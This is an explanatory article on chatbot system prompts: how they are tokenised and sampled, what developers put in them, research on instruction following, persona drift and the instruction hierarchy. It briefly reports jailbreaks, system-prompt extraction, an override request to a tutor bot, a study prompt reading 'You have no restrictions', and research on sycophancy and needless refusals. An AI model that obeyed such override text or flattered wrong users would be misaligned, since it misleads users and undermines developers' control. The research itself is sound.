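# Controlling Chatbot Outputs Through System Prompts, and Their Unintended Effects

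## What a system prompt is and who writes it

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a software developer places before a user's messages to set a chatbot's role, rules and tone. When a customer types a question into the chat window on a shop's website, the language model receives the shop's instructions followed by the question, and answers using both. The customer normally sees only the question and the answer. The shop can rewrite its instructions in minutes without altering the model, and the new wording then applies to everyone who uses the chat. Such changes have repeatedly produced outputs that developers did not expect.

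The provider is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and it sets some rules that nobody else can override. The developer builds a product on the model and writes its system prompt. A developer may be a shop, a hospital or the provider itself, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. The names of the messages vary between companies and have changed over time. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) renamed its "system" role "developer". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds. Most people still call either kind of message a "system prompt".

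### The text that the model continues

A language model predicts which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. To write a reply, a program runs the model, picks one token from the prediction, adds it to the end of the text and repeats until it picks a token that means "stop". Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind a widely used library for running models, explains that chat models still "continue a sequence of tokens". The screen shows a conversation as separate speech bubbles, but the model processes it as one long string.

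Role markers are special tokens that divide that string into messages, showing where each message starts and ends and whose it is. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the guide to the format that the company's downloadable gpt-oss models use, includes a shop assistant as an example. The string opens with a start marker and a label for the role, which is "developer" in this format and "system" in most others. The shop's instruction, "You are a helpful shopping assistant", comes next, followed by an end marker. The customer's message has a start marker, the label "user", the words "I need to buy coffee, soda and eggs", and an end marker. The string ends with a start marker and the label "assistant", and the model writes what follows. If the customer answers, the application adds the model's reply and the customer's answer to the string and sends all of it again, including the shop's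 instruction.

Hugging Face warns that without the final marker, a model may continue the customer's message instead of replying to it. Formats also differ between models, even between two built from the same original model, and using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. The application, not the model, adds the role labels. But a label is still only a token in the string, and it has an effect because the provider trained the model on text containing such labels.

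That training happens in stages. In pre-training, the provider has the model predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a "base" model. A base model given the shop's string might continue it with a reply, more lines from the customer, or an essay about shopping. The provider then trains it further on conversations in the marked-up format, where the assistant's part answers the user and follows the instructions at the top. Each example adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make similar replies more probable. Providers usually add a stage in which the model generates its own replies, each reply gets a score (the reward signal), and the kinds of reply that score well become more frequent. The trained model can also follow instructions that were never in the training data, without any code written for them. In one of Hugging Face's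 examples, the system message is an instruction to reply in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The reply begins with "Matey" and explains that helicopters are not food.

Training makes a model tend to follow instructions but does not guarantee that it will. The shop assistant's prompt in the OpenAI guide also specifies an exact data format for the shopping list, but the guide cautions that the prompt will "only influence the model's behavior". A developer who needs that format every time has to write a formal grammar for it and have the program enforce that grammar as it picks each token.

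The same prompt can also give different answers on different runs, because the program picks tokens partly by chance. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the program samples one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the shop's model gives "Sure" a 60% chance of opening the reply, "Great" 30% and "I" 10%. About four runs in ten will open with something other than "Sure", and the replies will then diverge, since every later prediction depends on the words already there. Even if a second run had a 99% chance of matching the first at each token, a reply of 200 tokens would come out identical only about 13 times in 100. Developers can often reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so halving the temperature squares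 each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The 60, 30 and 10 become roughly 78, 20 and 2. At zero the program always takes the most likely token, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Because of this variation, a developer learns little about a new instruction from one good answer.

### Who supplies the text

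The string in a real product is much longer than the shop's, and its parts come from several sources. In the gpt-oss format, a system message comes first, with the model's identity, the date when its training data ends, today's date, and a setting for how much the model should reason before it answers. The developer's instructions come next, followed by descriptions of the tools the developer has connected. A tool is a program the model can call, for instance to look up the weather. Its description gives its name, a line on what it does, and the details it needs, such as a city. To use the tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the string as another message, and starts the model again.

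Many products add text about the user, such as notes saved from earlier conversations (which companies call "memory") or preferences the user entered on a settings page. Programming assistants use even more sources. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how Claude Code, the company's coding product, assembles its text from the system prompt, "skills" (short guides for particular jobs), memory, and files named CLAUDE.md in which a team describes its own code. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* covers a similar set of sources and advises developers to trim them.

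No single author sees all the instructions. According to the OpenAI document, developers who use the company's models may not know that it has inserted system messages, let alone what is in them. Users may not know about those messages or the developer's. The provider writes its rules before it has seen most of the products they will govern. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call the result a "prompt stack", in which one reply can reflect instructions from several parties who can't see all of each other's text. Instructions can conflict even within one company. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments".

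Providers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions for when they conflict. OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* in October 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies for *Configuration, Not Conscience*. For five Claude models, they compared the prompt that Anthropic publishes with a version that outsiders had extracted. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the extracted ones about 20,200, and most of the additional text described tools and how to use them. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the extracted versions are accurate, but they are unlikely to be wholly invented, because in four of the five pairs between 76% and 94% of the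 published text's five-word sequences also appeared in the extracted file. The published prompt is probably only one of several parts of the text the model receives as its system prompt.

### What developers put in a prompt, and why they edit it

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, sorted the contents of 1,309 system prompts into seven topics:

- the role the model should play, such as a writing tutor or a customer service representative
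- its abilities and special knowledge
- tone and the layout of answers
- safety, security and the law, including what to refuse
- the setting it operates in, such as the time and the available tools
- general principles, such as objectivity or the handling of private information
- the quality of answers, for example accuracy and relevance

All seven appeared both in prompts for general assistants and in single-purpose prompts, such as one for teaching German to beginners. Role and identity took up more than 40% of the text segments in single-purpose prompts and a little over 25% in general ones. A role often comes with a persona, a character or manner of speaking for the model to maintain. Facts such as today's date belong in a prompt because a model's training data stops at some earlier date, and the model has no dependable way to work out the current one unless the application supplies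 it.

Counting words gives a different picture, and suggests that commercial system prompts contain more operating instructions than statements of values. Patsakis and colleagues used a simple program to sort each paragraph by its main function. It put 58% of the words under tools and procedures, 12% under formatting and style, 5% under safety and 3% under identity. These figures are rough, since only 35 of the 48 decisions that Patsakis and colleagues checked were right. The choice of prompts helps explain the difference from the study by Neumann and colleagues, in which 1,107 of the 1,309 prompts came from custom chatbots set up by ordinary users. Those prompts tend to be short and mostly about character. Patsakis and colleagues also looked at lines that developers had stressed with words such as NEVER or CRITICAL, and found that 639 concerned the use of tools and 56 concerned harmful content.

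A developer who dislikes how a chatbot behaves could in principle have the model retrained, but that takes training examples, computing time and new tests. Many developers also rent a model over the internet and have little or no means of retraining it. An instruction edit, meaning any addition, removal or rewording in a deployed system prompt, can be made in a text editor. Because the application sends the whole prompt with every request, an edit can take effect at the next message and can be reversed just as fast. According to one of the 287 papers in Neumann and colleagues' literature review, developers can "instantly govern model behaviour by editing" prompts.

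xAI's chatbot Grok shows the pace this allows. The company keeps the prompt for its "Ask Grok" feature in a public repository, and Neumann and colleagues traced a week of edits there in July 2025. On July 9 xAI deleted a line that told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 12 it added a line that permitted much the same thing. On July 15 it removed a passage about dry humor and vulgarity and added an instruction that answers must not rest on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Retraining a model three times in a week to try out such changes would be impractical.

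Because system prompts are easy to change, people skip checking their effects. Neumann and colleagues note that companies rarely report systematic evaluations of what their system prompts do, and that many seem to write and revise them ad hoc. A company can restore an earlier prompt, but that doesn't change the answers users have already received.

### Three complaints about a prompt

When a chatbot with a system prompt does something unwelcome, people often say that "the prompt went wrong", which can mean three things that need different fixes. Suppose the shop's prompt includes the line "Recommend only products that we sell".

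A customer asks for a coffee grinder, and the chatbot suggests one that only a rival stocks, even though its system prompt tells it not to recommend rivals' products. The instruction clearly applied, but the model didn't follow it. The cause may be chance in sampling, a conflicting instruction from another layer, or training that didn't make the model reliable enough on this kind of request. Running the same conversation many times is a sensible first step because it shows how often the failure occurs.

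Another customer writes that the kettle has scalded her hand and asks what to do. The chatbot recommends a burn cream from the catalogue and leaves out cold running water, which the shop does not sell. This time the model applied the instruction too widely. The author meant it for people choosing what to buy, but the wording covered everyone. An instruction's scope is the set of conversations in which it changes the output, and here it was larger than the author had in mind. Anthropic reports a milder case in Claude Code, whose prompt used to tell the model to write no comments in code by default and to keep any comment to one short line. That was wrong for some requests, since a user may like comments and very complex code may need long ones. Anthropic accepted the trade-off because older models often wrote incorrect comments. For newer models, it replaced the rule with an instruction to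 match the surrounding code.

Now suppose someone at the shop adds a line telling the chatbot to call the house brand the best on the market and to hide that the shop owns it. The chatbot does so in exactly the conversations the writer intended. The model worked and the wording was precise, but the instruction should not have been there. The problem is the person's decision, or their right to make it if nobody approved the edit. More training in following instructions would only make the chatbot promote the house brand more reliably, and the chatbot would pass a test of whether its replies match the prompt.

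A customer may not be able to tell why a chatbot praises a poor kettle. It could be ignoring an instruction to give honest advice, applying an instruction to stay positive too broadly, or following an instruction to sell that kettle. Distinguishing these cases requires the full text the model received, which a developer does not have if the provider's messages are hidden.

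## How an instruction changes a model's output

### Odds instead of rules

A line in a system prompt is part of the text that the model continues, and it affects the reply only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that come next. This differs from a rule in an ordinary program, such as one in a shop's checkout software that blocks any order larger than the stock. The computer runs that rule on every order, with the same result each time.

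Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot which kettle to buy. Without a relevant instruction, 2% of replies open with a question about what the customer needs, and the rest open with a recommendation. The shop adds the line "Ask what the customer needs before you recommend anything", and the share of replies that open with a question rises to 40%. The odds of an opening question rise from 2/98 to 40/60, a factor of about 33. The program turns the model's raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so multiplying the odds by 33 is the same as adding about 3.5, the natural logarithm of 33, to the scores of the tokens that begin a question.

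Adding a finite amount to a score never brings a probability to exactly 100%. If the shop added a second line as strong as the first, the share would rise to about 96%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. With 10,000 such conversations a day, two lines would still leave about 440 exceptions, and three about 14.

The 40% is also an average over different customers. If a customer writes "cheapest kettle, no questions please", the model would open with a question perhaps 0.1% of the time without the instruction, and multiplying those odds by 33 raises the share to only about 3%. For a customer who has no idea what to get, the starting share might be 30%, and the same instruction would raise it to 93%. Real instructions don't multiply the odds by one fixed factor everywhere, but the direction is right. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the exceptions, because the model then always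 chooses the likelier opening, so the instruction has no visible effect wherever a recommendation remains more likely than a question.

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) reports how text placed before a directive affects compliance. The model Kimi-K2 complied with a test directive 2% of the time when nothing preceded it, 12% when it followed meaningless filler, and 40% when it followed a meaningful prefix, such as an emotional appeal. Across five models, filler raised average compliance from about 4% to 26%, so a good part of the effect did not depend on the prefix's meaning.

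A model sometimes fails to follow even a perfectly clear rule. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so that every application had exactly one correct outcome. Over 642,430 applications, the probability of a correct replacement fell smoothly as the text grew longer and the number of rules increased. The model could handle about 37 rules before its success rate dropped below 95%, and only about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing.

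### What changes inside the model

A language model passes the string through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations, and the layer updates each list using the lists of the tokens before it, so a word in the system prompt can affect how the model processes everything after it. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much different kinds of instruction change the activations.

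The researchers tested 17 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using 20 short system prompts, four in each of five categories. They ran 100 general queries on each model, covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following, with each system prompt and with no system prompt.

To compare two runs they used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be the table of activations at one layer without the prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each number in its list, and let Y be the matching table with the prompt. After subtracting each column's average from that column,

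CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is a more intuitive route to the same number: list how similar each pair of tokens is in X, do the same for Y, and measure how closely the two lists agree. CKA is 1 if the pattern of similarities between tokens is unchanged and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common.

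Penetration depth is the share of a model's layers that a prompt changes noticeably, with the line drawn at a CKA of 0.95:

Pen(s) = (1/L) · Σ 1[CKAₗ(s, s₀) < 0.95]

Here L is the number of layers, s is the prompt, s₀ is the run without one, and CKAₗ is the average at layer l over the 100 queries. The bracket equals 1 if a layer's CKA is below the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a prompt that pushes 16 of 32 layers below the threshold has a penetration depth of 50%. When Usama and Chang compared activations under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their figures it is about 16, which is still a comfortable margin.

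The averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights were:

| Category | One of its four prompts | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
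| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Length does not explain the ranking, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts. The larger models showed the same gap between persona and safety prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, penetration was 81.5% for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts. Among the personas, penetration rose with the distance from a chatbot's usual manner, from 36% for a kindergarten teacher to 61% for a Shakespearean actor speaking in iambic pentameter. Penetration also varied by model, averaging 3.6% across all prompts in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

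One of the four "safety" prompts was permissive: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Usama and Chang plotted CKA layer by layer for this prompt and for the three restrictive ones, and the two curves had an average correlation of 0.997. They concluded that permission and restriction use "identical computational pathways". The correlation can't support that conclusion, because CKA measures how much a layer changed but not in which direction, so two prompts that push a model in opposite directions can produce the same curve. Usama and Chang also don't report a correlation for unrelated prompts, such as a safety prompt and a cooking prompt. Those curves might correlate strongly too if some layers of a model change more than others whatever the prompt.

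Usama and Chang also trained a simple classifier to guess a prompt's category from the change in activations. In the 14 smaller models, it was right 97.8% of the time on average, against 21% by chance. It did well at every layer, so information about the safety prompts was present throughout. The researchers therefore describe a safety instruction as "read but not deeply acted upon", and give this as the reason jailbreaks, messages written to get around a model's safeguards, keep succeeding.

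The researchers ran two further tests to try to connect the activations with behavior. In the first, called activation patching, they ran each model with a system prompt but overwrote the activations at the five layers the prompt had changed most, using those from a run without the prompt. They then did the same at the five layers it had changed least. If the most changed layers carry the prompt's effect, overwriting them should alter the output more, and it did in 16 of the 17 models. But the test used ten programming questions and counted how many lines of the output looked like code. It shows that these layers matter for format, but not whether they affect refusals.

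In the second test, Usama and Chang compared each model's answers under different prompts using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Across the 17 models, those with deeper penetration tended to give more varied answers, with a correlation of 0.761. Because this correlation compares models rather than kinds of prompt, it does not show that a prompt with shallow penetration has little effect on what a given model does. Word overlap is also a poor measure of safety, because a dangerous answer and a harmless one on the same topic can share most of their words.

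The choice of queries is a more basic problem. Usama and Chang describe all 100 as general and none as harmful. An instruction to refuse requests about violence should ideally not change the answer to a factual question about geography, so a penetration depth of 7.3% on these queries could just as well mean that the safety prompts had the right scope. To test whether the prompts work, one would have to send harmful requests with and without them and count the refusals.

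A refusal may also need only a small internal change. The opening tokens have to switch from something like "Sure" to something like "I can't", and the rest of the response follows from them. Usama and Chang cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses. CKA is particularly insensitive to this kind of change. Because the formula first subtracts each column's average, adding the same numbers to every token's activations leaves CKA at exactly 1, however large those numbers are. For other small changes, Usama and Chang prove that the drop in CKA shrinks with the square of the change, so a change one tenth the size lowers CKA about one hundredth as much.

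The study's models are mostly from 2024, and the largest is far behind current commercial models, which providers have trained much more heavily to follow system prompts. The study establishes that personas and formats change how a model processes an ordinary question much more than safety instructions do, which is a narrower finding than its title suggests.

### Whether cautionary prompts work

Studies of outputs give a better idea of what cautionary instructions achieve, but the papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed disagree. Several report fewer unsafe outputs when the prompt states explicit values, while others report that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions. Differences in models, prompts and tests could explain the disagreement, and both results are unsurprising if instructions work by changing the probabilities of outputs.

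When researchers at Mount Sinai in New York planted false medical details in simulated cases, chatbots repeated or elaborated on them up to 83% of the time. Adding a simple caution to the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025).

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested system prompts meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. The commercial models they tested were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, plus Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each question came with a statement supporting a different answer from the model's own, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook or an expert. On half the questions, the model's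 own answer was wrong and the statement was right. With the system prompts, the models gave way to the user less often, but they also accepted the trustworthy source less often, although the prompts mentioned only the user. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87). The prompts seem to have made the models less likely to change their answers in general, including when a change would have been an improvement.

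The models differed in the same way as the prompts. Claude Opus 5 adopted a mistaken user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted statements from a trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A developer who tested a prompt only on mistaken users would not see whether it also made the model disregard trustworthy sources.

### Long conversations

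The system prompt stays at the top of the string, and its effect can fade as the conversation grows beneath it. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation ran to 28 messages. After every four messages, a panel of models rated the latest ones on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54. In the 200 conversations without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student showed few signs of ADHD by the end.

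In another 1,000 conversations, Leins and colleagues tried several remedies, none of which stopped the decline completely. Reinserting the whole persona at intervals slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Intervening only after the score had dropped worked no better overall than following a fixed schedule. The best method used a second model, which compared the latest ratings with the early ones and wrote a short correction aimed at the symptoms that had faded. This method slowed the decline by 87%, and the average score at the end was 18.9. The second model used ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so the method may work less well in a product without such a list.

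Models can break instructions long before a conversation fills their context window, the largest amount of text they can process at once. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models broke the constraints in their brief within six turns, when the conversation filled at most 6.3% of the window. This may be partly because models adapt to the most recent message at the expense of earlier ones.

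Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found further evidence that models follow recent instructions more reliably. They simulated conversations of 50 turns in which the user set a condition at the start, such as avoiding all pronouns. Average accuracy across 11 models dropped by 26% between the first turn and the last, though the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. The average drop was 38% when the user set three conditions at the start and 63% when the user introduced them one at a time. But when the user replaced an old condition with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. These conditions were in the user's messages, so the percentages may not apply to system prompts.

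A common hypothesis, which Leins and colleagues also discuss, is that the prompt loses influence over the next token as other text accumulates. That text includes the model's own earlier replies, so each reply that departs from the prompt probably makes another departure more likely. It isn't clear how far this goes. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off and that reminders lower that level, whereas the ADHD persona was still fading at the 28th message. Leins and colleagues suggest that in conversations about a task, the other party keeps mentioning the goal when making requests, while the friend in their experiment never restated the persona.

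### Wording, order and layout

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can have different effects on a model. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that presents each task in several versions, some reworded and some with a distracting addition, and gives credit only if the model succeeds on all of them. GPT-5 was the most robust model, yet it scored 18.3% lower than under ordinary scoring. The largest drop was 61.8%. The scoring method causes some of this loss, since a model that succeeds 95% of the time regardless of wording will succeed on all three versions of a task only 86% of the time. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 61.8%.

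The order of instructions also matters, but its effect varies by model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models, including those of the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, followed conditions at the start of a list more reliably than those at the end, while Claude and Gemini models followed the later ones more reliably. Moving the most important line to the top may therefore improve a product on one model and make it worse on another. Repeating instructions is safer. In one experiment that Kutomanov reviews, users set requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns, and repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points.

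Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay and presented the same rules in four layouts. Headings and bullet points, which advice on prompts often recommends, had no reliable advantage over plain lines of text, and the difference was usually a percentage point or two. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception: with 40 rules, it followed 18 percentage points fewer of them when they were written as continuous prose than when they were written as plain lines. In many of the failures, it wrote no essay, only what looked like the end of its own checks on the rules.

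### The same text in a different place

A developer can often put an instruction either in the system prompt or in the text of the user's message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether this placement matters when the text says who the user is. They told six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, and asked for a description of each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For every group described, they took the gap between the most and least negative scores across users, and averaged the gaps. For five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, by as much as 0.335 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when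 the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described centrists neutrally when the user's message gave the same identity.

However, the experiment changed the wording as well as the position. The user's message contained only "I am" and the name of the group, while the system prompt named the group and also instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could by itself produce slanted descriptions, so the 0.335 is the combined effect of position and wording. The result is still a useful warning for developers who insert details about users into a system prompt, since they may well add a similar instruction.

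Eliav's experiment is a cleaner test, because the block of rules was identical in both places. The better place evidently depends on the model. With 160 rules in the user's message, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them, and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

The better position for instructions may also depend on what counts as success. *SCOPE* (2025) compared positions for a set of working guidelines on GAIA, a test in which a model completes tasks using tools. The model solved 32.7% of the tasks without the guidelines, 46.1% with them in the system prompt, and 41.2% with them in the user's message. Putting them in the user's message led to far fewer errors along the way (1,000 against 1,461), but the model also tended to stop early. The proposed explanation is that it followed the guidelines too strictly there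 and gave up on tasks that more exploration would have solved. When the guidelines were split between the two places, the model solved 35.8% of the tasks, the lowest of any placement.

Moving a rule out of the messages altogether has a much larger effect than any of these differences. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models office-style tasks with a rule to follow, placed either in the user's message or in a document in the working environment. In the basic version of the test, Gemma 4 31B broke the rule in 1.5% of tasks when it was in the message and in 66% when it was in the document. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 12.9% and 64.9%. All 12 models broke the rule more often when it was in a document, though for the six that broke it least often the difference was at most about five percentage points. The instruction hierarchy probably explains much of this, since it ranks text from outside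 sources below messages from developers and users. A company that wants its agents to obey a rule should therefore put it in the prompt as well as in the staff handbook.

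## When the system prompt and the user disagree

Suppose the shop sells in Quebec, and its system prompt includes the line "Answer only in French". A customer writes "Answer only in English, please" and asks whether a certain kettle switches itself off. The chatbot can't follow both instructions. Providers train their models to follow the instruction hierarchy to resolve such conflicts.

### An exact definition

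Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, use three levels of authority: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user's messages, and 2 for everything else, such as tool results and documents. Their definition, restated with sets, goes as follows. Let a(i) be the level of instruction i, and let S(i) be the set of all replies that satisfy it. The hierarchy drops i if there is another instruction j for which

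a(j) < a(i) and S(i) ∩ S(j) = ∅

In words, j has higher authority and no reply satisfies both. A correct reply satisfies every instruction that remains.

The customer's message tells the model which language to use and asks it a question about the kettle. Only the language instruction conflicts with the system prompt, so under the hierarchy the model should ignore that instruction and still answer the question. The correct reply explains in French whether the kettle switches itself off.

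If the model answers in English, it breaks the hierarchy by following the user over the system prompt. If it answers in French and adds an English translation, it disobeys both, because each asked for one language only. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) classifies such mixtures as "neither". The model may also refuse, for example by saying it can't help with conflicting requests. A refusal in French obeys the language rule but leaves the question about the kettle unanswered, even though the system prompt didn't forbid answering it.

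Partial answers and refusals are common. Hazan, Habler and colleagues (2025), in *Security Steerability is All You Need*, found that models tend to fulfill either all conflicting requests or none. In one example, the system prompt requires every response to name the capital of France, and the user asks for the capital of Belgium. They say a reply that names both capitals is hard to score, but by the definition above it is correct because it satisfies both instructions.

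They also designed a test in which the system prompt tells the model to reverse whatever text it receives, and the user's text is a question. The only correct output is the reversed question. None of 14 open models scored above about 67%, though some failures probably came from small models that can't reliably reverse a sentence.

The definition compares instructions two at a time, so it misses conflicts that appear only when three or more are combined. Suppose the system prompt limits replies to 50 words, and a customer asks for ten kettles with a 20-word description of each. A reply could name ten kettles within the limit, or describe two of them in 20 words each, but ten descriptions would take 200 words.

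### The order of authority at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI uses a longer ranking:

- Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions
- System: rules that only OpenAI can set or change, for example to treat younger users differently
- Developer: instructions from whoever builds the product
- User: instructions from the person using it
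- Guideline: defaults that even context can override, so that a user who asks for a realistic pirate thereby permits swearing
- No authority: tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages, unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority

The model should collect every possible instruction and give each one the rank of its source. It should then set aside any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same rank, or look like mistakes.

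"Conflict" here includes conflict with what the author evidently meant. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a recipe app for sports news. The app's prompt describes the model as providing recipes and culinary advice but doesn't forbid sports, so there is no conflict under the set definition. Under the Spec, the model should still decline. The model should also not let lower-ranking text change how it reads higher-ranking rules, whether that text contains orders, moral appeals or logical arguments. If a student tells a math tutor bot to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the bot should keep giving hints.

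OpenAI gives developers broad latitude over users, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. A few protections apply everywhere, including commitments to protect people's privacy and not to let the models be used for mass surveillance or for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI makes further promises only for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. These include easy access to safety-critical information and openness about the important rules behind the model's behavior. OpenAI encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it, so users of the shop's chatbot have fewer guarantees than ChatGPT users.

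The October 2026 revision kept the order but moved one rule within it. Mowshowitz points out that the rule about limiting side effects, such as deleted files or money spent, dropped from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. A new note says the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the ranking now belongs to a section on faithfulness to human intent, with added guidance on how the model should use memories and earlier conversation to interpret what people want. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

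Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also places the provider above developers and developers above users, but adds that this is not a strict hierarchy. It compares a developer to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but should give the developer less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instruction could be.

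The constitution lets developers restrict what Claude does for users, but not use Claude against them. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deceive users into thinking they are talking with a human, manipulate them against their interests, or take part in illegal actions against them, such as unauthorized data collection. The shop could therefore have Claude answer only in French and discuss only kettles, but Claude should still let the customer know when she needs to ask elsewhere.

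### Ranking or judgment

The two companies differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

OpenAI argues in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It accepts that some people will dislike the result in particular cases. Ranking instructions also lets developers predict what the model should do and testers check whether it did, and it gives users less reason to argue, since arguing can't change the order.

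The case for judgment is that people who write rules don't foresee every situation. If the system prompt requires French and a customer writes in English that the kettle has scalded her hand, a model that strictly ranks the system prompt above the user gives her first-aid advice in French. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. The revised Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, criticizes purely literal obedience but also warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. As a compromise, it says the model should point out overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person.

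Another weakness of judgment is that it relies on claims the model can't check. If a customer invents an injury, the shop loses nothing by replying in English but loses money by giving a refund. This suggests allowing the model more judgment where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, and less where they are serious. Protections for users are better as fixed rules, because if they depended on the model's judgment, a developer could weaken them by describing the situation misleadingly in the system prompt.

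### How often models follow the ranking

Obedience is hard to measure because models favor some outputs regardless of who asks for them. For example, a model might answer in English 80% of the time when the system prompt and the user disagree about the language, whichever of them asks for English. If the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French, the model appears to follow the system prompt 80% of the time. With the roles swapped, that falls to 20%. The system prompt's priority over the user has no effect in either case, but a tester who tried only the first arrangement would think the model fairly obedient.

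In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found biases of this kind in six leading models of the time. The models were inconsistent even on simple formatting conflicts, and they strongly favored certain types of instruction, whether those came from the system prompt or the user. Zeng recounts that some tended to prefer longer outputs or lowercase text. Geng and colleagues concluded that separating system and user messages did not establish a reliable hierarchy, and that careful prompting and further training helped only modestly.

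Zeng extended their work with 120,000 prompts for one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained two incompatible demands about language, length or keywords. In some, one demand was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. In the rest, both were in the user's message, which indicated which mattered more by attributing them to a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority.

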